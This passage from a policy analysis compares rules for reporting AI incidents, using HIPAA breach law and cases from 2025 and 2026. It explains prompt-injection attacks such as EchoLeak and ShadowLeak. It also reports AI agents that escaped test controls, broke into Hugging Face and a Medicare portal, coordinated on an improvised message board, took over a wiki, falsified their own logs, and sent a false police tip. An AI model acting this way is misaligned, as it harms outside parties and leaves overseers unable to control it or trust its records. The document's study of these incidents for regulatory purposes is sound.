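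Confidentiality does limit what everyone else can learn from an incident. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires public disclosure of incidents, and that nobody in the EU has a mandate to combine or publish the reports that different authorities receive. Developers then learn from each other's failures only if an official writes up the lessons. Removing names first, as NASA does for pilots, may not keep a company anonymous. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of the model or the test could identify the company to anyone in the field.

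## Proving that exposed data went unused after prompt injection or misuse

A presume-harm rule is fair only if an organisation whose incident was harmless can show it. When an AI system is involved, whether the organisation can do so depends on how the data was exposed. Researchers may have found a flaw that, as far as anyone knows, no attacker has used. Planted text may have made an assistant fetch or send data, an outsider may have used stolen access, or an employee may have pasted records into a public chatbot.

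### A flaw with no known victim

The best-known flaw of this kind is EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee. Copilot might later follow them, search the files and messages the employee could open, and pass what it found to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

The security company Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and told Microsoft privately. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft tried a fix in April, found more problems in May, and took five months in all to fix the flaw. Aim published its findings on 11 June.

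Microsoft told Goldman that it had addressed the issue "before our customers were impacted". Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, write that Microsoft had no evidence that real attackers had exploited the flaw. In SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft's position is that nobody had exploited it. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* goes furthest, with a headline that "there was no data breach". Reddy and Gujral report only what Microsoft had found, whereas the other two accounts make claims about what happened.

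In its statement to Goldman, Microsoft didn't mention which records it had checked or how far back they went, and Reddy and Gujral repeat the assurance without describing any logs. Microsoft may still have had good grounds for the assurance. It runs Copilot and knew from January what such an attack would look like, so it could have searched for one. But a hospital that used Copilot had to rely on Microsoft's assurance.

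HIPAA's presumption would not have helped here because it applies only after an improper access or disclosure, and a flaw is neither. According to Reddy and Gujral, more than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024. If the law had presumed a leak at each one, regulators would have received thousands of reports of leaks that probably never happened.

This leaves a gap, since a customer that never looks for an attack has no presumption to rebut. HIPAA's reasonable-diligence test might require a hospital to look for an attack once the flaw is public, but by then the logs may be gone.

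### When finding nothing means something

"No evidence of misuse" means that nobody has found any. It is evidence that no misuse occurred only if somebody looked and would probably have found misuse if there had been any.

Suppose that before searching, a company estimates a probability p that somebody took its data, and that its search would detect a theft with probability d. If the search never raises false alarms and finds nothing, the remaining probability of a theft is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

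A company can truthfully announce that it found no evidence of misuse even if its search had little or no chance of detecting any. If the chance of theft was 30% before the search, and the search had a 95% chance of detecting a theft, finding nothing lowers the chance of theft to about 2%. If the search had only a 5% chance of detecting a theft, finding nothing lowers it to about 29%. If the company has no relevant logs, the search cannot detect a theft, and the chance stays at 30%.

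Under a rule that presumes harm, only the company with the 95% search has much of a case for a waiver, so a regulator reading a risk assessment should ask what the search would have caught.

### Planted text and stolen access

Attackers try prompt injection outside laboratories. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers planting prompts in several popular tools for building AI applications, to make agents run commands. The attackers couldn't see the agents' replies, so they set up a separate signal to check whether the commands had run. An attempt like this doesn't show that any data left the system.

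The s1ngularity attack came closer to a theft through an assistant. Red Canary's *AI infrastructure* cites it as a case of malicious software packages targeting developers' AI command-line tools to harvest credentials. But the attack arrived in software developers had installed, rather than in an email or document an assistant was reading.

There seem to be few public cases in which planted text made an assistant send out a named victim's data. Attackers may seldom succeed, or victims may seldom notice. EchoLeak gives some reason to suspect that victims seldom notice. Its hidden instructions could also tell Copilot not to mention the email they came from, so an employee who asked Copilot why it had opened a file would have learned nothing useful.

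Thefts using stolen access are better documented. In 2025, attackers took data from customers of Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, using Drift's access tokens (digital keys that let one program into another). They also took tokens for other services connected to Drift, according to Trend Micro. Its analysts say the requests looked legitimate because an AI agent's job is to read large amounts of data. The victims could therefore have complete logs and still struggle to tell the attackers' requests from the agent's.

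The attackers who got into Vercel, a company that hosts websites, had a similar advantage. UpGuard explains that a Vercel employee had given Context.ai, an outside AI tool, broad access to a work account. The attackers stole the tokens for that access from Context.ai and used them to impersonate the employee without passing the usual second login check.

In both prompt injection and misuse, an outsider got in, so a presume-harm rule would apply from the start and the company would have to work out what the outsider copied. One useful method is to match each file the agent opened to a user's request. This can reveal activity that a simple count of logins would miss, such as the agent opening 5,000 customer records at 3 a.m. when nobody had asked it to.

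The security company Dragos found a way to detect theft without using anyone's logs. Its researcher HD Moore describes the work in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), and KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) adds detail. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing fake secrets, such as keys to empty cloud accounts. Each secret existed in only one prompt, so anyone who tried to use it must have read that prompt or a copy.

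Attackers used secrets that Dragos had sent to three AI hosting companies. In the largest case, they stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, a couple of hundred in all. None of the three companies knew until Dragos told them, so before then each could have truthfully said that it had no evidence of misuse.

Some of the stolen prompts carried a "Zero Data Retention" setting, which is supposed to stop a provider from storing them. Dragos thinks the attackers in the largest case copied requests as they arrived, so a promise not to store them would have made no difference. Separately, an unnamed Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret links in roughly two thirds of the requests marked against retention or data collection. People in Beijing and Shanghai opened one link 24 days after Dragos sent it. A hospital therefore shouldn't treat such a setting as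 proof that nobody kept its data.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' prompts to outside AI hosts, responded by removing three hosts and notifying customers who might have been affected. Neither company has said whether these were the three hosts that Dragos caught. OpenRouter seems to have notified people because their data might have been exposed, much as a presume-harm rule would require.

Planted fake data is better at proving theft than at ruling it out. Suppose a hospital puts a fake patient file among its real ones, and a thief who copied the files would use the fake one 60% of the time. If the chance of theft was initially 30% and nobody has used the fake file, the chance falls only to about 15%. This would help the hospital's case but probably wouldn't justify a waiver by itself.

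### Records pasted into a chatbot

When an employee pastes records into a chatbot, the organisation usually knows exactly which records were shared and where they went, but it doesn't know what the AI company did with them afterwards.

In October 2026, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore notified 3,182 patients that a worker had uploaded a spreadsheet of their data to an AI tool the hospital had not approved, as Diaz (2026) reports in *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*. The spreadsheet included names, treatment dates, record numbers and medications, but no Social Security numbers, according to *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026). The hospital had the worker delete the prompt, the conversation and the file from the tool's history, and asked the AI company to delete the data too.

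The hospital probably could not have waived notification on those facts. The data identified patients and described their care, and the AI company had received it. HHS was willing to trust a physician who destroyed a misdirected fax, but he had a professional duty of confidentiality. A company that runs a public chatbot generally has no such duty to the patients, and a request to delete the data is weaker evidence than the company's confirmation that it did so. The hospital would have had a better argument if the company had confirmed in writing that no employee had viewed the file, that it had not used the file for training, and that it had erased every copy.

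Deleting the conversation before anyone copies it may also destroy the hospital's best evidence of what the employee uploaded and what the chatbot did with it. *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) advises companies to preserve evidence as well as contain the exposure.

In March 2025, a contractor for Australia's New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet about flood victims to ChatGPT. It had more than 12,000 rows and covered up to 3,000 people, according to iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT*. The authority did not announce the breach until October, about seven months later. It then confirmed in *Resilient Homes Program data breach* that the upload had affected 2,031 people.

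The authority's first notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, reported no evidence that any information had become public but added that "this cannot be ruled out". The state's cybersecurity agency kept searching the internet and the dark web for the data, according to GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025).

That search was worth doing, but it could detect only publication. If an AI company's employee read the spreadsheet, or the company kept it for training, no trace would appear on the dark web. In the formula, d might be fairly high for publication and close to zero for everything else.

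### Who holds the records

Four kinds of record can establish what an AI assistant did with data, but the hospital that uses the assistant (the deployer) often doesn't hold all of them.

| Record | What it can show | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, including the material the assistant read | Whether it received planted text, and whether a user asked for what it did next | The vendor, and the deployer if the contract provides for a copy |
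| Retrieved files | Whose records it opened | The deployer, if the files are on its own systems |
| Tool calls, such as sending an email or opening a web page | Whether it tried to pass anything on | The vendor, or whoever runs the tool |
| Outbound traffic | Whether anything left, how much, and where it went | Whoever owns the servers that sent it |

The last row is the easiest to get wrong. Researchers demonstrated a flaw called ShadowLeak in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a user's Gmail account. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers, so the stolen data would leave from there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the transfer might therefore not appear in the user's browser or in the monitoring on a company's own devices. A security team that checked only those devices could find nothing and wrongly conclude that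 no data had left.

More than two companies may be involved. Dragos traced about 2,000 of the routes its prompts took and found that several hundred passed through a system it couldn't identify. A hospital can't request logs from a company it doesn't know is involved.

A presume-harm rule is awkward when the vendor and deployer are separate, because the hospital has to justify its waiver with evidence that the vendor holds. The vendor has little to gain from searching its logs for proof that its product leaked. Still, the presumption gives the hospital a good reason to negotiate access to those logs before it buys the product.

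Short log retention can remove the evidence before anyone knows to look for it. Suppose a hospital kept its Copilot logs for 30 days. When Aim published EchoLeak on 11 June 2025, those logs would have reached back only to 12 May, so the hospital could have checked at most the last few weeks before the fix and nothing from January to April. With 180 days of logs, it could have checked the whole period from Aim's discovery. Even 180 days would have been too short in the Australian case, because logs of the March upload would have expired before the authority announced the breach in October.

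Microsoft had known about EchoLeak since January and could have preserved its own logs then. Its customers didn't know to do the same, because Aim and Microsoft had sensibly kept the flaw secret until the fix was ready. A vendor that receives a credible report of such a flaw should therefore preserve the relevant logs for its customers, even if it would normally delete them.

Keeping everything for years is also risky, because prompts to a hospital's assistant are full of patient data and a large archive of them would be worth stealing. The hospital could keep full prompts for a short time and keep less sensitive details for longer, such as the time of each action, the identifier of each file, and the size and destination of each transfer. These details are often enough to determine whether any data left the hospital's systems.

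### Forty patient files

Suppose a hospital uses an assistant that runs on a vendor's servers. The assistant reads a message in a nurse's inbox that contains planted instructions, then opens 40 patient files the nurse never asked for. The hospital's system logged each opening, but the outbound logs are missing, so nobody can tell whether the assistant sent the files anywhere.

It would be risky for the hospital to argue that no breach has occurred on the grounds that it allows the assistant to open patient files and there is no sign that an outsider saw them. The outsider chose what the assistant did, and HHS reasoned in 2016 that a ransomware attacker who takes control of health data has acquired it. Hospitals did not have such assistants then, so HHS might not extend the reasoning to them. But a hospital that didn't report the incident for this reason would be relying on a convenient reading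 of the rule, as Sentara did.

If the presumption applies, the hospital has to consider HIPAA's four factors.

| Factor | Outbound logs missing | Complete logs show that nothing left |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Names, diagnoses and medications of 40 people | The same |
| Who received it | Possibly whoever planted the text, who has no duty of confidentiality and is probably hostile | Nobody outside the hospital and its vendor |
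| Whether anyone acquired or viewed it | The assistant opened the files, and nobody knows what happened next | The assistant opened the files, but no outsider obtained them |
| Mitigation | The hospital can disconnect the assistant, but can't get a promise from an unknown sender | Disconnecting the assistant prevents a later transfer |

Without the outbound logs, the hospital can't show a low probability of compromise. It has to write to the 40 patients within 60 days of discovering the breach and include the incident in its yearly report to HHS.

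If complete logs show no transfer, the hospital can show that no outsider got the data, even though it is just as sensitive. The hospital could then probably waive notification, as long as it keeps the logs and its written assessment.

The word "complete" matters because a clean result from partial logs is weak evidence. Suppose that before checking, the hospital puts the chance that the assistant sent the files out at 50%. Its own firewall would catch only 40% of possible transfers, because most would start from the vendor's servers. A clean firewall log therefore lowers the chance only to about 38%. If adding the vendor's logs would let the hospital catch 98% of transfers, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2%, which the hospital could defend as "low" much more easily.

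The logs must also come from a system that the assistant can't edit, because AI agents have sometimes falsified their own records.

The restored logs may also show that the assistant sent six of the files to an outside address. The hospital must then notify those six patients, but may be able to waive notice to the other 34.

The case is harder if the log shows a single outgoing request of 3,000 characters but not its contents. The request is too short to hold the 40 complete files, but it could hold 75 characters about each patient, enough for a name and a diagnosis. Unless the hospital or the vendor kept the text of the request, the hospital should notify all 40 patients.

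If the vendor takes ten weeks to produce its logs, the 60-day deadline will have passed and the hospital will already have had to notify. So a contract that promises logs within a week is much more useful than one that promises them "on request".

Notifying only 40 patients would cost $480 at the $12 per notice assumed earlier, probably less than a day of a forensic analyst's time, so the investigation may not be worthwhile. If the assistant had opened 40,000 files, the letters would cost $480,000, and good logs could save the hospital most of that. The presumption therefore rewards good logging mainly where an assistant can reach many records.

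A harm-first rule would not require the hospital to report, whether or not it had the logs, since nobody has shown that a patient came to harm. An event-based rule that listed successful injections would require a report in both cases. A rule that copied the federal definition of a control incident might not require one, because the guidance excludes actions caused by prompt injection.

### OpenAI and the Italian regulator

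A company can also report a leak promptly and still face a penalty for failing to notify. This happened to OpenAI after a bug on 20 March 2023 let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. The bug also exposed names, email addresses, billing details and partial card information of paying subscribers.

According to Chiara (2025), in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*, OpenAI fixed the bug the same day, published a notice on its website and emailed 440 affected users in Italy. It also told the Irish data-protection authority within the GDPR's 72-hour limit, and assumed that authority would inform the other authorities. OpenAI had judged that the leak did not pose a high risk to people.

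Italy's authority, the Garante, opened its investigation after reading about the leak in the press. On 30 March it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. In November 2024 it found that OpenAI had violated Article 33 by failing to notify it of the leak.

Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop", a company with a main office in the EU deals mostly with the data protection authority in that country. OpenAI had no recognised EU office at the time of the leak, so the Garante held that it should have notified the authority in every EU country where the leak affected people.

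The Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI covered more than the missing notice. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) describes how the decision also covered OpenAI's legal basis for training ChatGPT and the information it gave users. The decision further covered OpenAI's lack of age checks and its handling of a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered.

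On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland in February 2024, when the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment while the Italian case was still pending. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the duty to notify. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close*, that question now falls in principle to the Irish authority, though the court did not address whether Ireland will pursue it.

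The case is therefore weak authority on the burden of proof, because nobody disputed that the data had leaked and OpenAI did not claim the leak was too harmless to report to a regulator. PPC Land lists an "unreported data breach" among the Garante's findings, which is a little misleading, since OpenAI had reported it to Ireland's regulator.

But if the EU adopts the higher threshold now proposed for telling regulators, a company's own risk assessment would matter much more, because a judgement like the one OpenAI made in March 2023 would excuse the company from telling any authority. The Commission's proposed single entry point for the whole EU would at least have prevented the argument over which authority to tell, though the member states' version, with one entry point in each country, might not have.

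## The AI laboratory incidents of 2026 under each rule

When ChatGPT leaked billing details in 2023, OpenAI could tell which users to email. The incidents that AI developers disclosed in 2026 were harder to assess because an agent had usually acted on someone else's computers during a test. The developer often found out weeks later, and only people outside the company could tell what damage the agent had done.

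### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had relaxed some of their usual safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. Agents running on those models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and that 700 joined the attack.

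According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from about 17,600 logged events. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found the agents could have changed its private source code, but saw no sign that they had altered public models or datasets.

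OpenAI learned almost by accident that its own agents were responsible for the breach at Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI asked it to cancel some credentials that had turned up in an internal investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the intruder had used them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI made its role public the next day.

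If 20 July counts as the date of discovery, OpenAI knew from the start that its agents had broken into another company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that it was still unclear that week whether the agents had taken customer or partner data. Fifteen days later, on 4 August, OpenAI was a day away from presenting a detailed timeline at a security conference. It published its full technical report on 26 August.

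Nobody knew of a death or injury on any of these dates, so a rule triggered only by such harm would not have required a report. A rule that presumes data is compromised after a break-in would have required a report on all three dates, because OpenAI couldn't rule out a compromise in July and had confirmed one by late August. An event-based rule that listed break-ins would also have required all three reports.

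The burden of proof mattered less here than which harms the law counts. There was strong evidence from the first day that the agents had compromised another company's systems, so even a harm-first rule could have required a report if it counted the compromise as harm.

### California's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that had not happened. One of the three is loss of control, which counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury, even though the term seems to describe 700 agents attacking another company.

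The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developer. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined its three requirements and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, though they found room for doubt about each requirement.

The first is that the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents had clearly got around controls, but when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide it.

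The second is that the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding OpenAI's kind of test. Arnold and Llerena point out that OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, did not plan for an attack on a real company. Their reading is closer to the statute's wording, which excludes only tests meant to elicit the deception itself.

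They thought the third requirement, a materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet, because an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than mass death. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed, which offers some support for the opposite view.

It later emerged that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the argument for deception and means a developer can't safely rely on records its agents could alter as proof that an incident was harmless. Snow testified 16 days before OpenAI and its outside investigators published their findings, so California may have decided without the best evidence for a duty to report.

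The burden of proof could have made a difference here. If SB 53 had presumed deception whenever an agent escaped its controls, OpenAI would have had to report unless it could show that its agents had hidden nothing. Under the law as written, a developer that doesn't yet know whether its model deceived it has no clear duty to report. Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a developer to already have the information that a report is supposed to produce.

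### What happened in Brussels

At the end of July, Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of their incidents before making them public, Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

The AI Office later judged that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, and sent the companies formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed this in October and described the inquiry as an investigation. A Commission spokesperson was more cautious in December, saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

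Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI owed the EU a report. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face breach was reportable under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines support them by counting cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code of practice that OpenAI signed sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches.

On the other reading, the Act's own definition doesn't cover the breach. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, note that the breach caused none of the harms the definition lists, and that the Commission's guidelines aren't binding. The duty to report also applies only once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it never released, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. But agents running on a second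 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so the duty may still apply to some of what happened.

The case for a duty to report seems stronger under the code OpenAI signed than under the Act. The Commission may never have to settle the question, because its inquiry is mostly about other matters. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that its requests cover subjects such as security, external evaluation and monitoring. The possible violation Stanciuc describes is a failure to assess risks during internal research. Even that is contested, since the Act exempts research and some lawyers think the exemption covers testing.

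A company that reports voluntarily can also limit what it reveals. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the incident, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Their investigation therefore left out the earliest warnings.

### When OpenAI could have known

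OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before 20 July. In late May an internal team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the board to move through OpenAI's network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They decided the test didn't need to stop.

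The date that counts as discovery makes a large difference to a 15-day deadline.

| Possible date of discovery | What OpenAI's staff knew | Report due after 15 days | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet | Around mid-June | The attack on Hugging Face was about four weeks away |
| 27 June | Agents were using the message board to move through OpenAI's network | 12 July | The agents had been inside Hugging Face for a day |
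| 5 July | Agent activity had caused an outage, and the security team was investigating | 20 July | Hugging Face had announced the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | 4 August | OpenAI had announced its role |

The three earlier dates don't matter under a presume-harm rule that applies only when an agent enters another organisation's systems. If the presumption starts when an agent reaches the internet without permission, OpenAI would have had to file a report in June or give a written reason then for not filing one. An event-based rule that listed unauthorised internet access would also have required a report then.

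A report to a regulator would not have stopped the agents. However, to have the report waived, somebody at OpenAI would have had to find out what the agents had done with their internet access and record why it was harmless. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board, although other staff had traced an alert to it eight days earlier. A written assessment from June might have reached those leaders, but it might also have been wrong, since the staff who looked into the alert saw no reason to stop the test.

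### The Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and tests and found another intrusion in mid-August. On 18 June, a model researching the cost of Australian healthcare had got into parts of the Medicare statistics service that the government says were not public. The model reached four Australian government systems in all, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026).

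On 10 September, OpenAI told the agency that runs the service, in an email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff read the email on 11 September and alerted Australia's cyber intelligence agency four days later.

The known harm is small. OpenAI says the model saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither side has found evidence that it reached anyone's medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model also wrote files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining that allegation in late September, and OpenAI's published account did not confirm it, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026).

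If reports were required only after death or injury, none would have been due in mid-August, 15 days later or when the dispute became public. A presume-harm rule about access to data would have required a report from the start, because *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports the government's position that the model opened non-public files, and OpenAI says the model saw internal file names. Under a presume-harm rule about risk to people, OpenAI might have justified a waiver, since aggregate statistics identify nobody.

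The burden of proof matters most for the disputed files. Suppose that in mid-August the evidence supported anything from a 1% to a 20% chance that the model had altered something on the server, and that a report was required at 10%. A harm-first rule would have let OpenAI not report, because the lowest defensible figure was below the threshold, while a presume-harm rule would have required a report because OpenAI couldn't rule out a 20% chance.

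OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but it now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Waiting for better facts is sensible when nobody else can act in the meantime, but the Australian government had the servers and could have begun its own search for altered files in August.

Who receives the report also matters. The American frontier AI laws send reports to state offices, so even if SB 53 had covered this incident, the ordinary report would have gone to California's government rather than Australia's. HIPAA requires organisations to tell the people affected as well as the government. Without a similar duty in an AI law, the owner of a hacked server could first learn of the hack from the press.

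### Anthropic's models and Gemini

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. In October it disclosed several more incidents, in which its models had misused ordinary services without breaking into anything.

The incidents included the 20 visa applications, which Hoefer dates to May and August, and the false tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September and told the police about it in early October.

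In both cases, only the recipient could tell what harm had followed. The State Department knew that it had processed none of the applications, and the police knew whether anyone had acted on the tip. An AI developer is therefore in a different position from the hospital in the argument for presuming harm, because the hospital usually has the best evidence about its own incident.

A presumption can still work well here, perhaps better than it does for hospitals. To show that the visa applications were harmless, Anthropic would have needed the department to confirm that it had not acted on them, which would have meant telling the department what the model had done. The department had the most reason to know, and it would have found out even if Anthropic then qualified for a waiver.

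While an outside laboratory was testing Google's Gemini models, the models hacked three companies. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked it for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. When an outside laboratory runs the tests, a law also has to specify whose knowledge starts the reporting deadline. If only the developer's knowledge counts, a laboratory that recognises an intrusion but waits a month to mention it gives the developer an extra month to report.

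### The incidents compared

In the spring, OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. Nobody has shown that this did measurable harm.

The table applies one version of each rule to all seven incidents. The harm-first column uses California's definition without its deception clause. Under the version in the presume-harm column, the presumption starts when an agent enters another organisation's system without permission, and the developer can avoid reporting by showing that the risk to data and people was low. The event-based column applies the federal definition of a control incident as if reporting such incidents were legally required.

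| Incident | Known harm | Harm-first | Presume-harm | Event-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Limited private data and credentials taken | No report | Report | Report |
| OpenAI model in the Medicare portal | Internal file names and aggregate statistics seen; altered files alleged | No report | Report | Report |
| Claude models at three companies | Unauthorised access | No report | Report, unless Anthropic can show a low risk | Report |
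| Gemini models at three companies | Unauthorised access | No report | Report, unless Google can show a low risk | Report |
| OpenAI agents on the German wiki | Unwanted posts, no measurable damage | No report | Depends on whether taking over a dormant wiki counts as entering a system | Report |
| Claude model's visa applications | 20 incomplete applications, none processed | No report | Probably no report, because the model used a form on a live website and broke into nothing | Report |
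| Claude model's police tip | False information sent to police | No report | Probably no report, because sending a tip is not a break-in | Report |

The harm-first column gives the same result for every incident. Fischer and Presta likewise conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American states' definition. That isn't necessarily a fault in the rule, since someone who thinks the state should hear only about deaths and injuries can answer that these incidents caused none and that the public found out about them anyway. But the public found out partly because companies volunteered information, journalists asked questions and outsiders noticed things, and the state can't count on any of these next time.

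The event-based column is equally uniform, which makes the rule look easier to apply than it would be. For example, a developer could argue that 20 incomplete forms were not "significant". The federal definition also covers actions that nobody instructed, so a developer that had told its agents to hack something would have to show which actions its instruction covered.

Only the presume-harm column varies, mostly depending on which event triggers the presumption. If a legislature copied HIPAA closely and made the trigger exposure of personal data, the rule would not cover most of the incidents in the table. There is no evidence that the Medicare model reached personal records, and Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. The Hugging Face breach might qualify, depending on what the "limited private data" was.

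A presumption that started whenever an agent went beyond its task would cover all seven incidents, as the event-based rule would, but it would let developers waive some reports. Anthropic could probably waive the report on the visa applications once the State Department had confirmed that it had processed none of them. It could waive the report on the police tip only if the police confirmed that nothing had come of the tip. OpenAI could not waive the report on the Hugging Face breach on any reasonable reading.

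A legislature that adopts a presume-harm rule for AI has to choose what triggers the presumption at least as carefully as the burden of proof. Presuming harm after a break-in works for agents that behave like hackers, but it does little about agents that submit real forms or send real messages through services anyone may use. These cases may become more common as companies give agents more everyday work.

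### Incidents that nobody noticed in time

Every entry in the table that requires a report applies only if somebody has noticed the incident. In several of these cases, the developer took much longer to notice the incident than to report it.

OpenAI's email about Medicare arrived 84 days after the intrusion. If OpenAI found the intrusion on 15 August, it was unaware of it for 58 of those days and spent the other 26 deciding what to say. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the total to 61 days, but nearly three quarters of the delay would have remained, whichever side had to prove harm.

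The false police tip is a clearer case. Anthropic took about two months to notice it, then told the police at most a couple of weeks later. A stricter reporting rule could have shortened only the second delay.

None of the monitoring then in place caught the takeover of the German wiki. Outside researchers found it, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI also filed an incident report with the EU, although Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the AI Act required one. He also notes that the EU's code of practice lists monitoring public forums as one way companies may watch their models. Doing so might have revealed the agents sooner, but the code doesn't require it.

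The wiki case also involved a reporting delay. OpenAI's leaders knew about it for weeks before the company said anything publicly, according to The Next Web, citing Reuters. The Commission wouldn't disclose when it received OpenAI's report, so outsiders can't tell whether the EU learned of the incident before the public did. Because no damage was demonstrated, it is unclear which of the code's deadlines would have applied, if any.

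OpenAI's early warnings about the Hugging Face attackers were a different problem, because staff noticed the agents' behaviour but nobody recognised how serious it was. A reporting rule can help with that if it creates a presumed duty to report internet access without permission. Somebody then has to explain the access within a fixed time, and can't just close the alert and let the test continue. The rule can't help with behaviour that never produces an alert.

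Better reporting might still improve detection indirectly. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion because the Hugging Face breach had prompted it to review old tests. If a reporting duty had prompted a similar review after the 27 June alert, OpenAI might have found the 18 June intrusion in July rather than August. That would depend on how far back the review went and whether the reviewers knew what to look for, which a rule about who must prove harm would not determine.

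## Ways to write an AI reporting threshold

A legislature that has chosen who bears the burden of proof still has to decide when that burden applies and how a company can meet it. Wei and Heim list seven choices that face anyone designing a reporting system:

- whether the goal is learning or accountability
- who sends and receives reports
- whether the system covers safety, security or rights incidents
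- how far a risk must have developed before anyone reports it
- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether the reporter stays anonymous
- what the recipient does with a report

The burden of proof affects how far a risk must have developed before a company has to report it. Wei and Heim find that mandatory reporting systems generally cover serious harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. A company with missing logs often can't tell whether an incident was harmful or a near miss, so a law that treats the two differently must also specify which one to assume.

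### Changes since the summer of 2026

California, New York and the EU don't seem to have lowered their thresholds since the Hugging Face breach. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition, and the EU's July amendments mainly changed dates.

OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It also asked the state to require developers to monitor those models for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks 18 days earlier. The legislative session was almost over, and SB 53's definition did not change.

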